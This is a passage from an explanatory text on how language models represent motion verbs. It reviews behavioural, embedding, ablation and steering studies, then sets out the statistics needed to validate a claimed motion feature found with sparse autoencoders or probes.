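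Running the procedure at every layer, with raw vectors and the lookup table as baselines, would show where context starts to help. Separate counts for manner and path verbs would show whether the two groups share features or only the category label. Levin lists few path verbs, so their result would need a confidence interval. If a probe on the raw vectors recognises the held-out verbs but no small group of features covers them, feature splitting may be the reason.

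## Whether models treat motion verbs as a class

Even if a small group of features fired on every motion verb, the model might not make similar predictions for those verbs. Behavioural tests compare a model's predictions after different verbs, or its inferences from sentences containing them, without examining its vectors. One such study tests motion verbs directly, and another includes a small group of them.

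### Places and recipients

"Toby goes to the" and "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the" both end in "to the", but the first is likely to continue with a place and the second with a recipient. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, used this contrast to follow how GPT-2 small learns verb classes. They took 36 motion verbs and 35 dative verbs from Levin's lists. From Wikipedia, they collected 1,942 sentence openings for the motion verbs and 1,841 for the dative verbs, checking by hand for unwanted senses. The motion verbs include manner verbs like "crawl" and path verbs like "ascend".

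For each verb v, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities over its N openings:

P_v(x) = (1/N) Σ P(x | opening i)

They then compared verbs in pairs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D_JS(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

H is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. The divergence is 0 if two verbs lead to identical predictions and log 2 (about 0.693) if the predictions share no tokens.

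Suppose that only "airport" and "family" could come next:

| Verb | P(airport) | P(family) |
|---|---|---|
| go | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| walk | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| give | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| sell | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For "go" and "give", the averaged probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, with an entropy of 0.688. The two verbs' own entropies are 0.500 and 0.325, which average 0.413, so the divergence is 0.688 − 0.413 = 0.275. Within the classes, "go" and "walk" diverge by only 0.024, and "give" and "sell" by 0.010. The four pairs with one verb from each class diverge by 0.086 to 0.275, so every verb is closest to the other member of its class.

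Jian and Manning repeated the comparison at about 450 points during 400,000 training steps. They counted a verb as showing class behaviour if it diverged significantly more from the other class than from its own. They measured verb-specific learning by the average divergence within a class, which rises as "go" and "walk" begin to lead to different predictions.

### Classes first, single verbs later

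The motion and dative classes separated about 50 steps before verbs within a class began to diverge, and the separation was already clear at step 300. Divergence between the classes peaked around step 3,000, while verbs within each class kept diverging until the end of training. Three runs with different random seeds gave the same result. For another pair of classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", which both take "with", the classes began to separate at the same time as the verbs within them began to diverge.

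Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 learns abstract classes first and how individual verbs behave later. To rule out the training text as the cause of this order, they built a baseline that only counts which words follow each verb. In the baseline, verb-specific differences came first.

The design leaves some doubt about the verbs' role. The openings are natural sentences, so the classes differ in more than the verb. For example, "Gave away free burritos to the" includes something to hand over, so GPT-2 could predict a recipient from "burritos" rather than from the verb. Putting every verb in the same sentence frame would remove this clue.

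The class may also include verbs that don't describe motion. A place can follow "pointed to the" or "extends to the", although nothing moves. The comparison included no such verbs, so the result shows only that GPT-2 separates verbs followed by places from verbs followed by recipients, and motion is only one possible reason.

### A learner that only memorises

In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) reply that a learner with no classes can produce the same order. They simulated learners that estimate what follows each verb only from that verb's own examples. The simulation had 71 artificial verbs in two classes and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words, some of which it shared with other verbs in its class.

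One learner estimated the probability of word t after verb v as:

P̂_v(t) = (count of t after v + k) / (n + kV)

Here n is the number of words the learner has seen after the verb, and V is the vocabulary size. A larger k keeps the learner's estimates closer to its starting assumption that all words are equally likely. Suppose the first word after "go" is "airport". The probability of "airport" then rises from 0.001 to 0.50 if k = 0.001, but only to 0.002 if k = 1.

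The first learner treats "go" and "walk" as very different as soon as their first examples differ. The second barely reacts to single examples, so the words that a whole class shares have time to add up before the verbs drift apart. The simulations gave these results, where the last row is an idealised learner that moves smoothly from equal probabilities to the correct ones:

| Learner | Class first, % of runs | Single verbs first, % | Tie or no result, % |
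|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| k = 0.5 | 40 | 41 | 19 |
| k = 1 | 70 | 17 | 13 |
| No random variation | 85 | 12 | 3 |

The two tests also have different thresholds. The class test compares ranks, so it can succeed even when all the divergences are tiny, whereas Houghton and Kapatsinski's test for verb-specific learning requires an average divergence above 0.01. If "go" and "walk" diverge by 0.002 and both diverge from the dative verbs by 0.005, the class test can detect a difference even though the divergences are too small for the verb-specific test. Jian and Manning state no such threshold for their verb classes, though they use a similar one in an experiment on relative clauses.

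The reply shows that the order of learning is poor evidence for abstraction. It doesn't show that GPT-2 memorises, and Houghton and Kapatsinski accept that GPT-2 may learn classes first. The simulation also only partly explains Jian and Manning's baseline, which used k = 0.5. If that baseline covered GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, kV was around 25,000. A kV of 1,000 was enough for the class to come first in most simulated runs, yet single verbs came first in the baseline. Houghton and Kapatsinski do caution that their parameter values don't transfer directly to natural text.

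Similar predictions after "go" and "walk" don't require a shared representation of motion, because a model could learn separately that places follow each verb. Invented verbs would make a stronger test. If a model is given "The cat blicked out of the yard" and then predicts a place after "The cat blicked to the", it can't be relying on anything it learned about "blick" in training.

Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that a neural network's knowledge of a verb can be separated from its knowledge of the verb's class. Part of what a model learns about "give" is what "give" has in common with "sell", so learning the verb involves learning something about its class.

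### Verb classes in the lookup table

Some of what motion verbs share could already be in the model's embedding table. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) examined the tables of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B at a total of 339 points in training. They set the distance between two verbs to 0 if VerbNet puts them in the same class, then measured how well these distances matched the distances between the verbs' vectors in the table. They used random classes of the same sizes as a baseline. The match with VerbNet peaked about 15% of the way through training and then settled at a lower level.

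This is one score for all of VerbNet, so it doesn't show how well motion verbs group together. It may even be lower for a table that groups motion verbs broadly. "Crawl" and "arrive" belong to different VerbNet classes, so placing them close together doesn't raise a table's score.

Another of their results is more relevant to the difference between motion and travel. People have rated word pairs for similarity ("car" and "truck") and for relatedness ("car" and "road"). In Pythia's final table, distances between vectors correlated with the similarity ratings at 0.56 but with the relatedness ratings at only 0.21. For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. If this pattern extends to verbs, Pythia's table should place "travel" closer to "walk" than to "airport", but Papadimitriou and Prince did not test that.

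### Word order and verb meaning

Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, studied what a model needs in its training text to learn verbs. They trained small RoBERTa- and GPT-2-style models on about 10 million tokens of speech to children. One version of the text kept the word order but replaced the nouns, adjectives and adverbs around each verb, so that "eat your supper" became "eat your one". Another kept the words but shuffled their order. Zhu and colleagues then tested how well each model could recover the original verb in normal sentences or pick it over alternatives.

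Shuffling the text harmed the learning of verbs more than replacing the surrounding words did. For nouns, replacing words did more harm, so the verb result probably doesn't just reflect a model trained on shuffled text doing badly on any normal sentence.

Physical verbs depended less on word order than mental verbs such as "think". In the GPT-2 models, shuffling lowered accuracy by 5 points for physical verbs and 9 for mental ones. But the physical verbs include "say" and "sit", and only "come" describes the subject travelling somewhere, so the study gives no separate result for motion. It suggests that models learn verbs largely from the sentence patterns around them, which would make a class of motion verbs hard to distinguish from a class of verbs that occur in similar patterns.

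### "Was crossing" and "crossed"

A model can predict a place after "to the" without determining whether anyone reaches it. "She was walking" implies that she walked, but "She was crossing the bridge" doesn't imply that she crossed it, because she may have turned back. Linguists call this difference the imperfective paradox, and it arises because crossing, unlike walking, has a natural endpoint.

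Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, wrote 400 test items with 100 verbs that have an endpoint and 100 that do not. A model reads a premise and decides whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. This table illustrates the four groups of items with invented examples:

| Group | Premise | Conclusion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: endpoint, interrupted | She was crossing the bridge, but it collapsed before she reached the other side. | She crossed the bridge. | False |
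| B: no endpoint, interrupted | She was walking in the park, but a storm drove her indoors. | She walked in the park. | True |
| C: endpoint, outcome not given | She was crossing the bridge. | She crossed the bridge. | Unknown |
| D: no endpoint, outcome not given | She was walking in the park. | She walked in the park. | True |

Ma and Miyao tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and told them to use strict logic. All seven were at least 97% accurate on group D. On group C, Qwen2.5 was 47% accurate, and the other six were at most 6% accurate because they almost always answered "True". This pattern fits a crude rule that anyone who was doing something did it. Accuracy was only 3–47% even on group A, where the premise rules out completion.

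The verbs with endpoints fall into four classes, with these average accuracies over the seven models:

| Class | Number of verbs | Group A | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to a goal ("cross") | 8 | 46% | 16% |
| Consumption ("eat") | 9 | 30% | 9% |
| Change of state ("melt") | 44 | 21% | 7% |
| Creation ("build") | 39 | 18% | 9% |

The models did best on motion, although in group C they were still wrong about five times out of six. Ma and Miyao suggest that models associate an act of creation with producing its object more strongly than they associate a journey with reaching its goal. The interruptions might also have been clearer in the motion sentences, since each motion verb had its own.

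The eight verbs in the motion class are also an odd set, since "locate" does not require movement. The others are "climb", "cross", "hike", "fly", "mail", "deliver" and "catch". The 16% in group C amounts to 9 correct answers out of 56, five of them from Qwen2.5. The differences between the classes were statistically significant, but the test treated the seven models as the sample. It is therefore better evidence that these verbs would be easier for other models than that other motion verbs would be easier too.

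Larger models did much better overall. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on group C rose from 0% with 1.5 billion parameters to 91% with 32 billion, then fell to 84% with 72 billion. Prompting was less successful. When Ma and Miyao told Llama 3.1 8B to imagine three ways the event could fail, its accuracy on group C rose from 2% to 97%, but its accuracy on group D fell from 98% to 0% because it also rejected valid inferences, such as that people who were running ran.

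### Similar vectors, better answers

Ma and Miyao also compared vectors for phrases like "was crossing" and "crossed". The median cosine similarity was about 0.78 for motion verbs and 0.75 for creation verbs. Classes with more similar vectors had fewer wrong answers of "True" in group C (r = −0.93, p = 0.07). If similar vectors caused models to confuse a process with its result, we would expect the opposite, with motion harder than creation. Ma and Miyao infer that models represent the difference between process and result, but that an expectation of success overrides it when they answer.

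However, the vectors came from BERT, which was not among the seven models that answered, so the comparison can't show that any model represents a distinction but doesn't use it in its answers. The correlation also rests on only four points, one per class, and the similarities of 0.78 and 0.75 barely differ, since they correspond to angles of about 39 and 41 degrees.

Vectors from the right models wouldn't be enough either. Later layers can depend on a small difference between similar vectors, so high similarity is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Low similarity is also weak evidence that it has one. A model could distinguish "was crossing" from "crossed" perfectly and still fail the test, because it also has to represent that crossing has an endpoint and walking does not, which comparing two forms of the same verb doesn't measure.

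### Ablation and steering

Researchers need a causal intervention, such as ablation or steering, to show that a model uses information about motion. Ablation removes a feature from the model's vectors to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Steering adds a feature to test whether more of it can produce the behaviour.

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simple way to ablate sparse features, which is to subtract each one's contribution, f_j d_j, from the residual stream at each token. Steering, as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) defines it, adds a feature's direction, here with a chosen strength α:

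x′ = x + α d_j

Subtracting a general motion feature could have no effect on "walk" if a word-specific feature has absorbed the motion information. Removing a whole direction v, found with a probe, avoids this problem. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives the formula, where μ is the average vector and v has length 1:

x′ = x − ((x − μ) · v) v

If a vector lies 5 units above the average along v, the formula subtracts 5v and leaves the components perpendicular to v unchanged. The study applies this formula to the language a model answers in, not to motion. As a control for steering, the study adds random vectors of the same length as the real change. With 2,048 dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to v, so its effects are a measure of how much any disturbance of that size would alter the output.

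Testing thousands of features one by one is slow. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) narrows the search with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature affects a chosen output. Researchers can then directly test the features with the largest estimated effects.

How the output changes also matters. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ablation of the features a model uses to give the first letter of a verb. The model still ranked single letters highly, but many were wrong, such as "K" and "E" for "break". Similarly, after a motion feature is removed, the most likely words after "to the" might still be places, but different ones.

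No published study appears to have ablated or steered a motion feature and measured the effect on what a model predicts about motion. The closest, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, 2026), examines verb bias, the tendency of a verb to occur with some sentence structures more than others. Editing verb bias in vectors extracted from language models shifted which structures the models preferred. Zhou also found that the same vectors contain error signals that the models do not use when producing sentences, so information can be present in a vector without affecting the output.

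### An experiment on motion

"She crawled to the" and "She whispered to the" would make a good starting pair. Both verbs describe manner and the frame is the same, but only "crawled" describes motion. The researcher would find a motion direction using other verbs, remove it from the vector at "crawled", and compare the probabilities of places and people as the next word:

score = log P(places) − log P(people)

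If the probabilities were 0.40 and 0.05 before the change and 0.20 and 0.10 after it, the score would fall from 2.08 to 0.69. The change should be made at the verb, because a direction found at "the" might only indicate that a place name or noun is coming.

A lower score alone would not identify motion, since the direction might stand for any verb that leads to a place. Other openings could separate these explanations:

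| Opening | Effect of removal if the direction represents motion | Effect if it represents "a place will follow" |
|---|---|---|
| She crawled to the | Places less likely | Places less likely |
| She pointed to the | Little change | Places less likely |
| She walked for ten | "Miles" less likely than before, compared with "minutes" | Little change |
| She whispered to the | Little change | Little change |

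Steering should have the opposite effect. Adding the direction at "whispered" should make places more likely and people less likely, while random changes of the same size should not. The test would need many verbs, including path verbs, that were not used to find the direction.

Repeating the intervention at every layer would show at which layers the verb's vector still affects the model's output. Once attention has carried the information from "crawled" to later tokens, changing the vector at "crawled" should have little effect, even if a probe can still detect motion there.

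## What a small set of test words can show

A quick study can look convincing on very little evidence. In a hypothetical example, a researcher runs ten motion words and ten other words through GPT-2 small and examines them with Bloom's autoencoders, which are real and have 24,576 features at each layer. The motion words, each placed after "Yesterday she", are walked, ran, crawled, climbed, jumped, swam, drove, flew, travelled and arrived. The other words, each placed after "The", are bread, window, idea, music, doctor, garden, letter, silence, teacher and price. One feature at layer 6 fires on all ten verbs and none of the nouns, and the researcher reports it as a motion feature.

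### Ten out of ten

A perfect score on ten verbs is compatible with a feature that misses many others. If the feature fires on a share p of all motion verbs, the chance of ten successes in a row is p¹⁰. That is still 11% when p is 0.8. The exact 95% interval ends where the chance falls to 2.5%:

p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.69

The feature could therefore miss up to 31% of motion verbs and, by the same calculation, fire on up to 31% of words like the ten nouns.

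The usual error bar does not show this uncertainty. It is calculated from the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share and n the number of words. When p̂ is 1, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes this problem in small tests of language models. In its simulations, even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which put the lower bound for ten out of ten at about 72%. It considers the exact interval too cautious, but the difference here is small. By the exact method, raising the lower bound to 90% takes 36 verbs without a miss, and raising it to 95% takes 72.

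Adding sentences is no substitute for adding verbs. Suppose the researcher tests each verb in 50 sentences and reports 500 successes. Results for the same verb tend to agree, so the 500 sentences contain less information than 500 separate verbs would. With N sentences in total, m per verb and a correlation ρ between results for the same verb, the effective number is:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 500 sentences provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues also tested a common correction for such clusters and found that it still gave unreliable intervals when there was little data.

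All these figures are valid only if the verbs are a random sample of motion verbs, but researchers tend to pick the ones that come to mind. Eight or nine of the ten verbs here describe a manner of moving. Even if the interval is narrow, the score is therefore weak evidence about path verbs such as "enter" and "ascend".

### From word lists to running text

Half of the words in the study describe motion, but in ordinary text the share is much lower. Suppose that motion verbs are 1% of tokens, and that the feature fires on 90% of them and on 2% of everything else. In 10,000 tokens, it then fires on 90 of the 100 motion verbs and on 198 of the 9,900 other tokens:

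share of firings that are motion verbs = 90 / (90 + 198) = 31%

More than two thirds of the tokens on which the "motion feature" fires are not motion words. The twenty-word study would probably not reveal this, because a feature that fires on 2% of other tokens has an 82% chance of not firing on any of the ten comparison words.

For 90% of the feature's firings to be on motion verbs, it could fire on only about 0.1% of other tokens. Confirming a rate that low with comparison words alone would require testing about 3,700 of them and finding no firings. It is much easier to run the model on ordinary text, randomly sample the tokens on which the feature fires, and count the motion verbs among them.

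### One feature out of 24,576

The researcher did not choose the feature in advance but searched the whole dictionary for one that fitted. Suppose the lists had been half as long, with five motion words and five others. There are 252 ways to choose five words from ten. If each of the 24,576 features fired at random on exactly five of the words, the number that fired on precisely the five motion words would be about:

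24,576 / 252 ≈ 98

With ten words of each kind, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten from twenty, so the expected number falls to 0.13. Searching all 13 of Bloom's autoencoders raises it to 1.7.

Real features don't behave like this, since most are inactive on nearly every token. At layer 9, where an average of 71 features fire per token, ten typical tokens would activate at most about 710 different features, and few of those would fire on exactly five. A better estimate of the number of chance matches is the number of features that fire on exactly five words, divided by 252. If there are 50 such features, the expected number of chance matches is about 0.2.

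Real features also respond to properties that words share, such as an ending or a position after "she", so they don't fire independently on each word. A feature that fires on "walked" is much more likely than average to fire on "jumped". In a sparse dictionary, a perfect match is therefore less likely to be a coincidence than the calculation implies, but more likely to reflect some other difference between the two lists.

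The calculation is more accurate for the 768 numbers in the model's own vectors, which vary on every token. If these numbers were unrelated to motion and varied independently, about three of them would still be higher on all five motion words than on all five other words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that showed a dead salmon photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, several summaries of the model's vectors correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than guessing.

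A Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For one of Bloom's dictionaries, this gives a threshold of about 2 in a million. A perfect split of ten words from ten has a probability of 5.4 in a million under random labels, so it narrowly fails. The correction is stricter than necessary here, because features that fire on none of the words could not have passed.

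Even after we correct for the number of tests, a result can be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that some effects are large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. A network with random weights still gives "walked" and "bread" different vectors, so a method can succeed on it just by telling words apart.

### Why a probe can always fit twenty words

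Suppose the researcher instead trains a linear probe on the vectors of the twenty words and reports 100% accuracy on those same words. This result was all but guaranteed. The probe has 768 weights and a constant, which makes 769 adjustable numbers. Each word adds one equation:

w · x_i + b = 1 for a motion word, or −1 for any other word

The probe can normally fit any labels for up to 769 words, because there are at least as many unknowns as equations. For example, it can fit all 1,048,576 possible labellings of twenty words.

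Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives a formula for what happens with more points. The result often carries his name, although he credits several earlier proofs. For N points in D dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can reproduce is:

L(N, D) = 2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, D)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A straight line in a plane can produce all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings are those that give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label.

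The formula requires the points to be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. Word vectors can violate this condition. For example, two occurrences of "run" after identical text have the same vector in a decoder, so no probe can give them different labels. But a set of twenty different words is unlikely to have this kind of problem.

A perfect fit can mean little even with more than 769 words. Cover shows that a random labelling has a 50% chance of being separable when there are two words per adjustable number, which is 1,538 words for GPT-2 small.

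He also asks what a perfect fit implies for a new point. With only twenty training words in 768 dimensions, some boundaries that fit all twenty put "trudged" with the motion words and others put it with the rest, so its classification is ambiguous. For random labels and many dimensions, new points remain ambiguous until there are more than two training points per adjustable number. At ten per number, or 7,690 words, about one new point in nine would still be ambiguous.

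Cover's result doesn't account for two things that make probes useful in practice: words with similar meanings often have similar vectors, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. A probe trained on twenty words may therefore classify a new word such as "trudged" correctly, but we have to test it on that word to find out. Control tasks address the same problem by checking whether a probe can also learn randomly assigned labels.

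### Near misses and unseen verbs

The feature in the imagined study may respond to any property that separates the two word lists. All ten motion words are past-tense verbs that follow "she", and the other ten words are all nouns. A feature for past-tense verbs would get a perfect score, and so would a feature for a woman's past actions.

A near miss is a word that shares as much as possible with the motion words except motion. In the table, each set of near misses tests a different explanation:

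| Possible explanation | Test words | Expected result for a motion feature |
|---|---|---|
| Any action, or the past tense | "Yesterday she slept", "stared" or "whispered"; also "she walks" | Silent on the still actions, active on "walks" |
| Word frequency | Rare verbs such as "trudged" and "pondered"; common ones such as "went" and "said" | Active on "trudged" and "went" only |
| Number of tokens | Motion verbs and other verbs that GPT-2 splits into the same number of pieces | Active on motion verbs of every length |
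| Sentence template | "The crowd ran" and "The crowd slept" | Active on "ran" only |
| Travel as a topic | "Airport", "luggage" and "passport"; also "The crab crawled" | Silent on the nouns, active on "crawled" |
| The word form, whatever its sense | "The boys climbed" and "Prices climbed" | Active on the first, and weaker or silent on the second if the category is literal motion |

The researcher has to decide whether the category includes metaphor before testing "prices climbed", because otherwise they could count either result as a success. The subject also has to come before the verb, as in any test of a decoder.

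The sentence template can affect the results even when it seems neutral. When Bondielli and colleagues tested 180 words in short sentences, some features fired on whatever token came first. Such effects are easier to spot when every word in both lists is tested in the same several templates.

Testing unseen verbs shows whether the result extends beyond the words that led the researcher to the feature. If the feature fires on "slithered", "hobbled" and "ascended", it isn't limited to the original ten words. If it fires on the first two but not on "ascended", it may represent manner of motion or informal vocabulary. The unseen verbs need their own near misses, since a past-tense feature would fire on all three.

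Evidence suggests that features found by comparing two sets of text often track such side effects. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that other researchers' methods would identify as reasoning features. Reasoning is a property of whole passages, not a word category. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into the ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. These figures include small effects and count each feature by its largest effect across several ways of inserting the words.

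Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. In up to ten rounds, it tried to write non-reasoning passages that would activate each feature and to paraphrase reasoning passages so that they wouldn't. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. But a persistent search will find a few exceptions to almost any label, and three counterexamples don't show how often a feature's label is wrong in ordinary text.

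Inserting words would also be the wrong test for motion, because a motion feature should fire when someone adds "walked" to a recipe. The other two tests would work well for motion. A researcher could write sentences without motion that resemble the feature's strongest examples, and could paraphrase motion sentences, for example by changing "she walked across the field" to "she crossed the field on foot".

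Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such shortcuts. Suppose a vector contains a cue of length 1 along a single direction, such as an upcoming "into", and another part of length 1 spread over 100 directions, such as the many ways of moving. Each of those 100 components has a size of about 0.1. A sparsity penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every activation leaves 0.8 of the cue but reduces most of the small components to zero. On average, at most about 5% of the squared length of the spread-out part survives. This model is simplified, with a perfect dictionary and no training, but it gives a reason why a feature might track "into" instead of the motion that usually goes with it.

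### The interpretability illusion in BERT

A label can also fit every example in one collection of text but not the examples in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected 624,712 sentences from four sources and recorded the final-layer vector of BERT's sentence marker for each one. For each neuron they examined, they read the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

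The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme depended on the dataset. Among Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher who had used only the novels could have concluded that the neuron represented a kind of motion.

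Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they came from the top of a neuron's range, the top of a random direction's range or a random draw:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern | 95% interval (exact method) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 of 25 | 59–93% |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 | 65–93% |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 | 4–32% |

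The samples are small, but the gap between random sentences and the other two is too large to be due to chance. The result for random directions is more troubling, because nobody would expect a random direction to represent a concept. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the layout of BERT's vectors. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, and within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they share a subject even if the direction has no general meaning. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns.

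Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers checked whether the frequency of common words rose or fell steadily as a neuron's value increased. Within a single source, it did for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four sources, though this is far more than chance would produce. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

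Later work found similar problems with automatic labels. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 had written their labels, which had some of the highest scores in a much larger set. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases covered by their labels, and only 50% of the text on which they fired matched the label. One neuron was labeled "verbs related to movement or running out of something". It fired correctly in a sentence about running to a store, but failed to fire in one about a fox evading capture and fired wrongly in one about ice cream.

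The high scores came from only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues show why this test misses errors. Suppose a neuron's label is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only on 2000. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, five random passages have a 0.5% chance of including it. Testing the neuron on words from its label would reveal the error.

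Checking only whether a neuron misses words, or only whether it fires on the wrong ones, is also an incomplete test of its label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared scoring methods on neurons whose function was already known. Used alone, precision scored 0.80 and recall 0.67, where 1 would mean that correct labels always ranked above incorrect ones.

Researchers have since also used the phrase "interpretability illusion" for misleading results from experiments that alter part of a model's vectors. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that use in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that even reasonable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion. Their objection doesn't concern the BERT result.

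### Refuting a claim and suggesting one

Small sets are much better at refuting claims than at confirming them. If a feature fired on 90% of motion verbs, it would fire on five or fewer of ten random ones only 0.16% of the time, so five misses are strong evidence against the claim. Sometimes two words are enough to refute a claim. If the feature fires as strongly on "slept" as on "walked", it doesn't distinguish motion from other actions in that frame. However, a feature can miss motion verbs because of feature absorption, so its misses don't refute the claim that the model represents motion.

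A small set can also suggest a hypothesis worth testing, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its statistical requirements. The researcher in the imagined study could try the layer 6 feature on ten new motion verbs and ten new still actions. With only one feature to test, there would be no search to correct for, and a perfect split would have a 1 in 184,756 probability under random labels. That would be strong evidence against coincidence, whereas the same score was weak evidence after searching a whole dictionary. The lower bound for motion verbs in general would still be 69%.

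### A minimum design

The numbers below are a proposal for testing one claimed motion feature, based on the calculations above.

1. Before looking at any activations, write down what counts as motion, including whether "prices climbed" does, which layers to search, and what result would count as failure.
2. Use one set of verbs to find the feature and a separate set of at least 100 motion verbs and 100 other verbs to test it. If it fires on 90 of the 100 motion verbs, the exact interval is 82–95%. If it fires on 2 of the 100 others, the interval is 0.2–7%.
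3. Match the two lists for frequency, tense and number of tokens, and put every verb in the same range of sentence frames. Calculate one score per verb.
4. Include path verbs, and report them separately. Add at least 36 near misses of each main kind: still actions, travel nouns and figurative uses.
5. Run the model on at least two very different kinds of text, such as novels and news. From each, label a random sample of 300 tokens on which the feature fires, without looking at the activation strengths. If 270 are motion verbs used in a motion sense, the interval is about 86–93%.
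6. Repeat the whole search at least 20 times with shuffled labels and compare the best feature from each run with the real one on the same measure. With 20 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.
7. Report how many features and layers the search covered, and list the verbs that the feature missed.

Shuffling the labels in step 6 tests for coincidence but not for confounds, so the matched lists and near misses are also necessary. Showing that the model uses the feature would also require an intervention.

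A researcher who has only the original twenty words can still search on half of each list and test on the other half. A perfect test result would then be five hits out of five, with a lower bound of 48%.
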